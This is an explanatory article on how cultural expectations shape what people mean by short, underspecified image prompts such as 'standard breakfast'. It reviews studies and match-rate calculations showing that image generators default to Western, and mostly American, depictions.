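# How culture shapes what people expect from short image prompts, and why image generators miss it

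## Short prompts and the pictures they leave open

An image generator, or text-to-image model, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) report in *Back to the Communities* that workshop participants said Google's Gemini almost always drew North American bacon and eggs for the plain prompt "standard breakfast".

The picture of bacon and eggs fits the prompt, but many people mean something else by breakfast, such as rice with soup and fish, flatbread and beans, or idli (steamed cakes of rice and lentils) with chutney. The prompt allows any of these meals. It is underspecified, which means that it leaves open details the picture must show. A generator's default output is what it draws when a prompt names no country, culture or group. A two-word prompt therefore gives users the breakfast they meant only if it matches that default.

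### Why a picture has to choose

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, used a cup of coffee to explain how statements differ from pictures. Someone who hears "The cup has coffee in it" doesn't learn how full or how big the cup is, or how dark the coffee looks. A photograph of the same cup conveys the same fact, but only by also showing roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. In Dretske's terms, the sentence carries the fact in "digital" form, with nothing more specific about the cup, while the photograph carries it in "analog" form, along with more specific information.

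Some facts can't be drawn without adding detail. A speaker can say that two objects differ in size without saying which is larger, but anyone who draws them has to make one larger. Likewise, anyone who draws a yellow ball between a red one and a blue one has to put either the red or the blue ball on the left, even if the description doesn't specify which.

An image generator turns a prompt into a picture, so it has to add details the prompt leaves out. *Draw and Tell* (2026), a paper on training image generators, includes a test on the hundred shortest entries in PartiPrompts, a collection of test prompts. These entries are one or two words long, such as "a key", "a road" and "five chairs". Even for a single object, the generator must choose a setting, a style and a composition. For a breakfast, it must also choose the food, drink and crockery, and whether to show cutlery.

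Pictures can leave some details vague. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Google researchers Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) suggest that a system could blur the background, use stick figures, or turn a person away from the viewer, so that the picture leaves open what the prompt left open. They call this "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", and they expect it to be hard or impossible in many cases. It does little for a prompt asking for breakfast, because the unspecified detail is the food itself, and blurring it would hide what the user asked to see.

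### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates three kinds of wording that everyday speech calls "ambiguous". "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. "Is bald" is vague because it has one meaning with borderline cases, people who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "I am going to visit one of my sisters", from a speaker with three sisters, has a clear meaning but does not specify which sister, so it is neither ambiguous nor vague.

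Breakfast prompts can be ambiguous, vague or underspecified. "A breakfast plate" is ambiguous because it can mean a piece of crockery or a plate with a meal on it. "A large breakfast" is vague because "large" has no exact threshold. Even when a reader takes "a breakfast plate" to mean a meal, the food is left unspecified. Researchers use these terms differently. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, but not every underspecified sentence as ambiguous. For image prompts, it is more helpful to reserve "underspecified" for prompts that are not ambiguous, because the two problems lead to different failures. If a generator draws an empty plate for someone who wanted a meal, the user can point to a misreading. If it draws eggs for someone who wanted idli, it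 has not misread the prompt, and checking the picture against the prompt will find nothing wrong.

Hutchinson and colleagues built their framework for exactly this kind of task, drawing a scene from a description of it, and they locate the difficulties in three places. One is ambiguous wording: in "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", either animal could be on the skateboard. Another is the manner of drawing, since prompts seldom state a style, a lens, a viewpoint or which way the subject faces. The remaining difficulty, and the one that matters most for breakfast, is missing content. Some content goes unmentioned because it is too normal to mention, such as the fact that people wear clothes. Some is implied by an event, like the knife in "a monkey cutting a cake". Some hides behind a broad category, as when a person holds "a toy". (Hutchinson and colleagues put certain kinds of vagueness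 under ambiguity and others under underspecification, so the encyclopedia's three-way split is the cleaner one.)

Their list of missing content also includes what they call geo-cultural context. In "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", what counts as breakfast or a pet depends on the culture. In "a man counting money in a car", national rules and institutions determine what the banknotes and licence plate look like and which side the steering wheel is on. This category arguably affects all the others, because a detail that is too normal to mention in one place may need to be stated in another.

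Pezzelle (2023), in *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, argues that underspecification makes language efficient because speakers save effort and listeners fill the gaps from the surroundings, shared knowledge and cultural conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an order for filet mignon, which does not specify cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will complain, but a butcher's customer will not, because the setting makes clear which is meant. Someone who types "a breakfast plate" into a text box is relying on the same habit rather than being careless, but there may be no setting to clarify what they mean.

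### From the user's idea to the finished picture

An image request has up to five stages: the image the user intends, the prompt, a revision of the prompt (in many systems), the generator, and the output. A cultural assumption can enter at any of them.

**The intended image** is the range of pictures that the user would accept as what they meant. The user may not have pictured every detail. *Non-commitment in mental imagery* (Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman, 2023) reports five studies in which more than 1,800 people imagined simple scenes, such as a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then said whether details such as the ball's colour had been part of the image. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78% of participants had left out at least two of nine details. Ullman (2023) adds in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, his own account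 of the work, that people had usually settled where things stood relative to each other, but seldom what a person was wearing.

The last of the five studies complicates any attempt to find out what users intend. When the researchers let people answer that the person's clothes were not part of their image, about 80% did. When the researchers instead left a blank to fill in, 99% described the clothes, sometimes down to the rips in the jeans. Ullman thinks people invent such details when asked, though he grants that they may have formed a rich image and then failed to retain it. If he is right, people surveyed about what they pictured will report some details they never pictured.

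A user may have idli firmly in mind and no particular tablecloth, yet still find some tablecloths wrong. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several reasons for leaving a detail out. The user may have a clear intention and expect the listener to infer it, or have a latent preference that surfaces only when a wrong picture appears. The user may also be delegating the choice, trusting the system's judgement but not accepting just anything, or may be truly indifferent. Every variation is acceptable only in the last case. Wagner and colleagues therefore define a task by the constraints the user states and those the user expects without stating them, and an acceptable output satisfies both. Culture supplies many of the unstated constraints.

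**The prompt** loses information, because people omit what seems obvious, and what seems obvious depends on where they live. Wagner and colleagues make the loss precise. They treat the process as a chain, from the output the user envisions (Y), to the set of outputs the user would accept (T), to the words (U), to the generated result (Ŷ). Each link depends only on the one before it, so a standard theorem of information theory applies:

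I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about what the user envisions, and I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the picture cannot contain more information about the user's idea than the prompt does. If one person means eggs, another means idli and both type "a breakfast plate", drawing better will not help the generator tell which dish each person means. The limit applies only to information that comes from the prompt. The user's location, their earlier pictures or their answer to a question would be a separate source.

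In **prompt revision**, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is made. Users of commercial systems typically cannot switch this step off, as Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. The published instructions for the rewriter in one image generator, *Lens* (2026), show how a cultural assumption gets into the prompt. They permit the rewriter to add "reasonable visual details" that make the image concrete, provided the additions fit the user's description. Bacon and miso soup are both reasonable details of a breakfast, and the instructions leave the choice between them to the language model.

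Some evidence suggests that language models pick one reading of a sentence without detecting that others exist. Wildenburg and colleagues found that the models they tested interpreted underspecified sentences much as they did fuller versions of the same sentences. Those models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old, so the result may not apply to the prompt rewriters in current products.

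**The generator** fills whatever gaps remain. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to do this by falling back on correlations in their training data. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, the generator Qwen-Image responded to neutral prompts with the stereotype in 52.5% of images and its opposite in 5.4%, as judged by an AI model. A second AI judge put the figures at 37.0% and 3.5%, a similar ratio.

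Users interpret the generated picture through their own conventions. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the critic Roland Barthes, for whom a photograph of fresh produce and a red chequered tablecloth conveyed "Italianicity" without any label. A breakfast picture can contain the right food and still look foreign to the person who asked for it. A system that returns a single picture is also built on the assumption that one answer is enough for everyone who types those words.

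### Two kinds of harm

A mismatch is a gap between the image the user intended and the one the generator returns. Many mismatches are trivial. Kiden and colleagues describe the rest using Shelby and colleagues' classification of algorithmic harms. Two of its categories fit image generators especially well.

Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group badly or fails to portray it at all. A workshop participant from Myanmar used detailed, direct prompts to request pictures related to Rohingya culture from almost every AI platform, but the faces and objects in the results looked very different from the real ones.

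Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others, or requires more effort from them. "Standard breakfast" produced bacon and eggs at once, while a north-east Indian breakfast took the workshop several rounds of prompting. The final picture may be good in such a case, so anyone who looks only at the picture will miss the harm, which is the extra work.

### Measuring the match

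It helps to put a number on how well a generator serves a group. For a group of users g and a prompt x, define the match rate as

M(g, x) = Σ_y p(y | x, g) × q(y | x)

The sum runs over the kinds of picture y that could answer the prompt. p(y | x, g) is the share of the group that means y when they type x, and q(y | x) is how often the generator draws y for that prompt. M is the chance that a random output is the kind of picture a random member of the group means, and the mismatch rate is 1 − M. Each y has to be a kind of picture, such as "a plate of idli", because an exact image would almost never match anything.

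Researchers can estimate q by running the same prompt many times and counting the results. Estimating p is harder because it requires knowing what people meant before they saw an output.

Suppose that 40% of users who type "a breakfast plate" mean eggs and bacon, 25% mean rice, soup and fish, 20% mean flatbread and beans, and 15% mean idli and chutney. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that everyone in a group means the same thing. The generator receives only the prompt and returns one picture. The table compares three ways it could behave.

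| What the generator draws (invented example) | Eggs group | Rice group | Flatbread group | Idli group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eggs and bacon | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Each breakfast in proportion to its share of users | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 28.5% |
| Each breakfast equally often | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The 28.5% is the sum of the squared shares: 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.285. A user has a 15% chance of being in the idli group, and a user in that group has a 15% chance of getting the right picture. The same reasoning applies to the other groups.

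No mix of the four breakfasts can raise the overall match rate above 40%. That rate is an average of the four shares, weighted by how often the generator draws each breakfast, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. A developer who tunes a generator for average satisfaction on this prompt will therefore get eggs every time, even if the developer has no preference for eggs and knows the shares exactly. Identifying which breakfast a user expects would take about 1.9 bits of information on average, and the prompt provides none of it.

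Suppose a user regenerates the picture until the right breakfast appears. If the generator draws breakfasts in proportion to the shares, a user who wants eggs needs 2.5 attempts on average and a user who wants idli needs between six and seven. Every group eventually gets the picture it wants, but the difference in attempts is a quality-of-service gap. With the fixed default, the user who wants idli never gets a picture of it.

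The formula also works for groups less uniform than these. If 70% of the people in some country mean rice and 30% mean eggs, a generator that always draws eggs has a match rate of 30% there. To account for people who would be happy with more than one answer, p should be the share of the group that would accept y, and the shares can then add up to more than 100%. If half of the flatbread group would accept eggs too, the fixed default matches 50% of all users instead of 40%. Tolerant users therefore make a narrow default look better. Some of the workshop participants were partly tolerant in this way. They agreed that a vague prompt needs some default, but objected to its always being a Western one.

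Average match and fairness between groups are different aims, and on this prompt they conflict. Moving from the fixed default to equal treatment raises match for the worst-served groups from 0% to 25%, but lowers overall match by 15 percentage points, and only the users who mean eggs lose out. The formula gives the size of this trade-off, but whether it is worth making depends on what developers owe to the smaller groups.

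## How people's expectations differ for the same words

A match rate depends on what share of a group has each kind of picture in mind when typing the same prompt. Few studies have measured those shares directly, so much of the evidence has to come from research on related questions, such as whether people mean the same thing by an ordinary noun.

### One noun, several concepts

People who share a language and a country still differ over what common words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* with 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. In the animal half, each person got one target word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals, and chose which animal in each pair was more like the target. For example, they might decide whether a finch is more similar to a whale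 or to a penguin.

Every pair came up twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Two people picked at random agreed only about 50% of the time. Random answers would also produce 50% agreement between people, but people would not repeat their own answers so reliably, so the participants had stable views that differed from person to person.

Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. The method adds a group only if doing so fits the answers well enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers set the expected noise to match how often people contradicted themselves, so that ordinary inconsistency would not create extra groups. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

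A sample that small misses rare variants. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey failed to catch. Its basic form is

estimated total = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of groups found, n the number of people, f₁ the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If many groups have only one member, many more variants probably remain unseen. If 100 people fell into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula would add about four, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version that also counts groups of three and four. Their estimates ranged from about 5 to 50, and they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

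That count exaggerates disagreement, because a variant held by one person in a hundred counts as much as one held by half the population. The chance that two random people share a concept is more informative. It ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. This chance is the sum of the squared shares of people holding each variant, the same calculation that gave 28.5% for a generator drawing breakfasts in proportion to demand. Seven equally common variants would give 14%. A figure of 70% requires at least 70% of people to hold the same variant, so most people do agree about at least one of the animals.

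In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was about the same as in the first experiment, so the result does not depend on asking people to make unusual comparisons, such as finches with whales.

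The participants in both experiments were all in one country, and Marti and colleagues expect a more varied sample to show more variation, so the results are a lower bound on how much people disagree about concepts. Neither experiment had participants picture anything, so the results don't show how much of this disagreement would affect what people imagine. Two people who disagree about whether a finch resembles a penguin may still imagine the same small brown bird.

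### Why the obvious goes unsaid

On every trial, the same participants guessed how many people out of 100 would give the answer they had just given. Their guesses stayed around two-thirds as the true share ranged from almost zero to about 80%, and rose only for answers that nearly everyone shared. Even people whose answer was almost unique usually believed they were in the majority.

The size of the error therefore depends on how common a person's answer is. Someone who guesses that two-thirds of people share their answer is about right if 65% do, but badly wrong, and unaware of it, if only 10% do.

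This matters for prompts because people leave out details they expect the generator to fill in correctly. Suppose that naming a dish takes five seconds and replacing a wrong picture takes twelve. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes a generator that draws each breakfast as often as people mean it.) A user who believes that two-thirds of people mean the same breakfast expects to lose 12 × 1/3 = 4 seconds on average by leaving the dish out, which is less than the time needed to name it. If only 15% mean that breakfast, the user actually loses 12 × 0.85 = 10.2 seconds on average. A user in a 65% majority who makes the same guess loses only 4.2 seconds, so leaving the dish out saves time for that user but not for the first.

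Extending the finding from animals to prompts is an inference, because Marti and colleagues measured what people believe about other people, and users may expect less shared understanding from a machine. Still, the finding could explain why users rely so heavily on what Wagner and colleagues call constraints that go unstated. Users who assume that everyone pictures the same breakfast they do see no need to describe it.

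### "Standard breakfast" in the workshops

Gemini drew the bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast" during three online workshops that Kiden and colleagues ran in March and April 2025. The 34 participants came from countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Lebanon, Mexico, Myanmar, Nigeria and Switzerland, and 29 of them described themselves as experts in a relevant field, such as cultural studies or AI. In small groups, they gave Gemini a generic prompt, then added a place or culture, then further details, and discussed the images it produced.

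Most participants thought the American breakfast a problem, though some accepted that a vague prompt needs a default of some kind. The disagreement is about where the fault lies. If any default is a harm, a generator that draws idli for everyone is as bad as one that draws eggs for everyone. If the harm lies in the same region winning every time, then a generator could keep a default for each prompt and still do better across many prompts. (Participants also proposed remedies, from showing several images to using the person's location.)

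Some expectations were very specific. For example, a generator might confuse canjeero, a Somali flatbread, with chapati or Ethiopian injera. An outsider may find a picture of a Somali breakfast with injera convincing. Other expectations were hard to put into words. A Swiss participant found the generated images "kind of off" but could not say why. People evidently can't always describe the image they intend as a list of objects, which makes such images hard to collect with a questionnaire.

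People who agreed that a picture was realistic could also disagree about whether it was acceptable. One group asked for children engaging with technology, then for African children, then for children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the village picture reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa. A British participant objected that the African children looked "very regimented", while the children in the picture for the generic prompt seemed to be enjoying themselves in a museum.

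In the workshops, people from many countries saw the default breakfast as someone else's. Their responses can't be used to calculate a match rate, because they were reacting to pictures already on the screen and nobody counted which breakfast each of them would have described. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and most participants were experts, who may be quicker than other users to notice a Western default.

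### Eight countries, with expectations written first

In the next stage of the project, Kiden and colleagues reversed the order and had people write down their expectations before they saw any images. The evaluation covered Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. For each country, a member of the research team and two outside evaluators from the same culture noted what an image should and should not include, then rated Gemini's pictures against those notes. The evaluation used 13 prompts per country and three images per prompt, for a total of 312 images.

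On average, evaluators found the pictures only "somewhat" responsive to the prompt and "somewhat" true to life. The Nigerian group was harsher about breakfast, and said none of the images met their expectations. One evaluator said the picture "does not pass the breakfast message to me". Another said none of them showed "a typical Igbo breakfast" (the Igbo are one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups).

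Her remark shows how a prompt can name a culture and still be underspecified. The prompt template had a slot for a nationality or a culture, but a prompt for a "Nigerian breakfast" would leave open which of Nigeria's many cuisines to draw. An Igbo evaluator may assume Igbo food without noticing, just as an American may assume American food when the prompt is "breakfast".

Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and judged about half of those demeaning. Breakfast images did comparatively well, with 15% judged demeaning, and birthday party images did worst. For Ireland, Gemini filled the birthday party with shamrocks, flags and leprechaun hats, as if it were St Patrick's Day.

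A picture can miss what someone expected without insulting them. The Nigerian evaluators rejected every breakfast image, yet they flagged only 3% of their country's images as demeaning. Stereotypes don't always offend people either. The Swiss group found stereotypes in all of its images but called none of them demeaning, explaining that Switzerland itself promotes this idealised view, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators judged 60% of their images demeaning. Gemini drew rural scenes and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator worried that such pictures would keep tourists away. Both groups were thinking about tourism, but the Swiss felt they had some control over how the world sees them.

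Of these studies, this one comes closest to recording intentions in several countries, but every prompt named a country, a town or a culture. The ratings therefore concern Gemini's depiction of a Nigerian breakfast, for example, and don't show what a Nigerian user would have in mind after typing "breakfast" alone. The published results also consist of ratings and remarks from the discussions, without a count of which foods the evaluators had written down.

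The number of images also overstates the evidence. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini often gave suspiciously similar answers to similar prompts made close together, and suspected that it was reusing stored material from recent requests. If so, three images for one prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

### Disagreement within a country

Comparisons between countries treat each country as a unit, and the evaluators often did not behave like one. To measure agreement within each group, Kiden and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

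α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Averaged over all the questions, the Pakistani group scored 0.53, the Irish group 0.42, the South Korean group 0.01 and the Nigerian group −0.06. On average, then, one Nigerian evaluator's rating of an image did not help predict the others' ratings.

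The Swiss group disagreed most about whether images were coherent, with a score of −0.26. Gemini had put some of its Swiss people in lederhosen, which belong to Bavaria in southern Germany. Only someone who could tell the neighbouring culture from their own would notice the mistake, and the group's only Swiss German gave one of these pictures the lowest possible coherence score, while the two French-speaking Swiss gave it the highest and second highest.

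In the South Korean group, only the youngest member found several images demeaning. She objected to the repeated double eyelids, which Korean beauty standards favour, and thought they added to the pressure on people to look a certain way. The other two evaluators, both 57, saw nothing demeaning in the example in the paper. Kiden and colleagues suggest that younger Koreans may be more alert to the issue.

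The Nigerian evaluators disagreed about pictures of "a person in Nigeria". Two men were satisfied with an image that the group's only woman found demeaning and unsatisfactory. She was the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria. Her gender, residence or own taste might explain the difference, but a group of three is too small to show which. It is equally unclear whether age explains the disagreement in the South Korean group. Residence did matter among the Irish evaluators, though in the opposite direction. Those living abroad minded the constant pints of Guinness more than those at home, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as emigrants.

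The two groups whose members agreed most, the Irish and the Pakistani, consisted of women of similar ages. A researcher who recruits a few similar people per country will find agreement within each country partly because the participants are alike.

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, found the same problem in interviews with 14 users of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They showed each person sets of 50 images, most of them generated from prompts that named the person's country or gender. A Canadian man of Asian descent saw nobody like himself in the results for "person from Canada". A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but none resembled her own people.

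An Indian man from a city thought it made sense for most of the pictures to show rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped for one or two that looked like him. A British woman had expected "person" to produce roughly equal numbers of men and women. Both expected a certain mix across a set of pictures, but a match rate measures only whether a single picture is right. A generator could therefore give each user an acceptable image every time and still disappoint them over fifty images.

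### Ranking pictures of "a person"

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a larger test with a prompt that named no country. In late 2023, they showed 133 crowdworkers of many nationalities 50 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1, now several generations old, had made for "a front-facing photo of a person". Each crowdworker chose 20 images and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, with the image closest to their expectations alone at the top and the furthest alone at the bottom.

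The researchers compared this ranking with how typical each image was of the generator's output. They measured typicality by averaging each image's cosine similarity (a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two images are) to the other 49. The two rankings did not even roughly agree, which suggests that the generator's typical person was not the users' typical person. The image that people most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality. The third most typical image appeared in 74 of the 133 diamonds, and 39 people put it at the very bottom.

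The crowdworkers agreed more about which picture was wrong than about which was right. Only 14 of the 133 (about one in ten) gave first place to the image that did best in the top two rows, while 39 (29%) shared a last choice. This is what one would expect if the images they had in mind were partly vague and became definite only when something clashed with them.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the result as a large gap between expectations and outputs. But the typicality scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.83, so even the least typical images were not drastically different from the rest. The crowdworkers could also choose only from the generator's 50 images, so anyone who expected a face that wasn't among them had to pick the closest one. The published ranking shows that people disagree about "a person", but it pools all the nationalities, so readers can't tell whether they disagree by country.

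### When a stereotype is what the user expected

In early 2025, Barve, Mao and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, most of them Black or Asian, for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025). Each participant read three to five short prompts, such as "a photo of a French person", and described or sketched what they imagined before seeing images from three generators. The interviewers revealed only at the end that the images were AI-generated.

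The descriptions were full of stock details. One participant expected the picture of a French person to show narrow streets, balconies, a small café and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Another imagined a scientist in a white coat and huge glasses, and explained that he was thinking of his roommate, a physics student. Participants often found stereotyped cues in the generated pictures fitting because they made the subject easy to recognise.

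They then compared two sets of images for each of nine further prompts, one generated from the original wording and the other from wording that a language model had revised to reduce stereotypes. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the revised version 47% of the time and the original 43%, and were undecided in the remaining 10%. This near-even split could mean that individuals' preferences varied from prompt to prompt, or that some people consistently wanted the familiar picture and others consistently did not. The pooled figures don't separate these explanations, which matters to a designer because a single compromise might suit people whose preferences vary but would suit neither of two groups with opposite preferences.

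For prompts about nationalities, many participants were describing somebody else's culture. One participant of East Asian background was unsure what a Bangladeshi person might look like, so they drew on Indian friends, but they felt surer about a Japanese person. Together with the workshops and the interviews with Stable Diffusion users, this suggests that the match rate for a prompt depends heavily on who writes it. An image of "a French person" in front of the Eiffel Tower may match what an American has in mind but irritate someone in Lyon. A picture can therefore satisfy the user and still do representational harm to the people it portrays. Raising the match rate will not remove that harm, and could worsen it where users hold the stereotype themselves.

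Barve and colleagues warn that 17 people in one country cannot support claims about other cultures. But their interviews show that what people say after seeing images can differ from what they pictured beforehand. Participants seldom mentioned gender or ethnicity when they first described jobs and nationalities, though some commented on them after seeing images. One participant said that the original images of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, matched his idea of beauty, but he preferred the more varied set once he saw it. A researcher who recorded only his final choice would have concluded that he had wanted variety all along.

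### Dishes and pictures that people chose themselves

Another approach is to ask people for their own examples of a shared category, without using generated images. Film studios already adapt to the differences this reveals. Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, mention that the film *Inside Out* shows broccoli as the vegetable that children hate, but uses bell peppers to convey the same idea in the version for Japan.

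To build a test for software that adapts images to other cultures, Khanuja and colleagues hired five people familiar with each of seven countries: Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, Portugal, Turkey and the United States. Each person listed five concepts that were common or representative in their country for each of a set of universal categories, such as food, beverages and celebrations. The researchers kept the five most frequent answers per category, collected images of them, and had three native speakers check the results, which left about 580 images.

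As evidence about short prompts, this collection probably exaggerates national differences. Someone in Japan asked to name "representative" foods may well say sushi, even if the word "food" alone would make them think of curry and rice at home. Keeping only the most frequent answers also makes each country look more uniform than its five informants were. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that culture varies from person to person, but they chose countries as a practical starting point because national policy shapes the media people see and researchers can sort image data by country.

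For *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) gathered a broader and less tidy collection. Volunteers described dishes connected to their own lives in a web form that spread through social networks. The collection covers 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Where they could, contributors added the time of day people eat the dish, the usual utensils and the drink that goes with it. A picture of breakfast has to show these details even though the prompt leaves them out.

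The entries for Nigeria show that any count of matched expectations depends on which things are treated as the same kind. Contributors supplied three dishes that English speakers might all call "pottage": adalu, úkwà and akìdì. A local expert confirmed that they are distinct, and that pottage in Nigeria is a broad category, like soup or stew. WorldCuisines, a larger dataset compiled from Wikipedia and related sites, has a single entry for pottage, which it assigns to many countries, but ten for Italian stuffed pasta. Under these categories, a generator that drew akìdì for a user who meant adalu would score a match, while one that confused two shapes of ravioli would score a miss. Coarse categories therefore hide mismatches for the cuisines that the data cover worst.

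Magomere and colleagues used the names contributors had given their dishes as prompts, then asked reviewers from each country whether the pictures showed the right food. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023, got 83% right for the United States but only 16% for Nigeria and 15% for Cameroon. It also tended to show African dishes in rough clay bowls, including some that contributors had photographed in other kinds of tableware. These prompts were much more specific than "a breakfast plate", so the failures come from the generator's lack of knowledge rather than a clash of expectations. Newer generators may well do better.

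The collection has its own gaps. It grew through personal contacts, the form was in English, and some regions contributed far more than others. It records which dishes people wanted to make better known, but not how many others in their country would think of the same dish first.

### Stating an intention and judging a picture

A study of what a short prompt means to people in different cultures would need participants from several countries, a prompt that doesn't name a culture, and answers collected before participants see any generated pictures. Each of the studies above meets some of these requirements, but none meets all three.

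| Study | Several countries? | Prompt without a named culture? | Answers before any picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiden and colleagues, workshops | Yes | Yes, at first | No |
| Kiden and colleagues, evaluation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues, ranking of "a person" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barve and colleagues, interviews | No | For some prompts | Yes |
| Khanuja and colleagues, collected concepts | Yes | No | Yes |
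| Magomere and colleagues, collected dishes | Yes | No | Yes |

It matters whether people see a picture before they describe what they expect, because a picture supplies answers as well as prompting them. Someone shown bacon and eggs may accept them because they had nothing definite in mind, or may find an objection they couldn't have stated a minute earlier. A survey in which people in 27 countries rated images from unlabelled prompts has the same limitation. Such ratings measure what people will accept, which is useful to a developer, but they can't show how much the picture shaped the answer.

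Asking first has its own risk, because people may fill a blank with details they never pictured, like the clothes in the experiments by Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman. An evaluator who has to write down requirements for a breakfast may invent a tablecloth. A good questionnaire would let people answer "I hadn't pictured that" and then ask which alternatives they would reject.

It would also need far more people. Suppose 40% of a country's users mean rice when they type "breakfast". There is about a 22% chance (0.6³) that three evaluators picked at random would all mean something else, so the country's most common breakfast might never come up. Estimating that 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 90 people for one prompt in one country. If French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss have different breakfasts in mind, each group needs its own sample of about 90.

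## What image generators draw when no culture is named

Researchers can count what a generator draws more easily than they can measure what people mean by a prompt. But they still need a way to decide which culture a picture of a kitchen or a plate of food belongs to, and their findings depend partly on the method they choose.

### Does it look like home?

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, left that decision to people. In the first large measurement of its kind, they recruited 540 participants in 27 countries to rate pictures of ten common nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. The pictures came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which newer models have since replaced. Half of the prompts named the participant's country. The rest named no place, such as "high definition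 image of a house". Each participant rated 40 pictures made from prompts that named no place, two per noun from each generator.

Participants rated how well each picture reflected the houses, roads or weddings in their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Four trick questions, such as one about apples next to a picture of mangoes, caught people who weren't paying attention.

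Prompts that named no country received an average rating of 2.39. Only the United States and India scored above 3. The table shows a selection of countries.

| Average rating, no country in the prompt | Both generators | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.24 | 3.46 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.03 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.91 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.78 |
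| Brazil | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.72 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 2.41 | 2.88 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 2.04 | 2.49 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 2.34 | 2.44 |

An average rating of 2.39 could mean that 35% of the pictures fitted perfectly and 65% not at all, or that nearly every picture was somewhat off, so these ratings can't be read as match rates. Low ratings can also have different causes for different nouns. DALL-E 2's houses averaged 3.95 in the United States and Canada but 2.09 in the other countries, as they would if the generator drew North American houses by default. A flag can be right for only one country, so almost everyone has to mark it down whatever the generator draws. A flag that scores 1 instead of 2.5 lowers a country's average by 0.15.

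Participants compared the pictures with their surroundings, not with what they had in mind, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying intentions. Someone in Finland who types "a beach" may well be hoping for palm trees, and would be delighted to get a tropical beach even though they would give it the lowest rating in this survey. Surroundings are probably a better guide to what people want when they ask for kitchens and roads, though the survey didn't ask participants what they would have wanted.

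Poor drawing may have lowered some scores too. Participants also rated how realistic the pictures looked. For prompts that didn't name a country, the correlation between realism and resemblance ratings was 0.62 for Stable Diffusion but only 0.21 for DALL-E 2. Newer generators draw more realistically, so their scores on the same survey might rise even if they still drew the same kind of house.

### More American than Western

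The ratings don't fit well with the common view that default images show the rich West. Basu and colleagues found no correlation between a country's score and its income per person (−0.03), and no significant difference between rich Western countries and the rest. South Africa and Brazil both scored higher than every European country in the survey.

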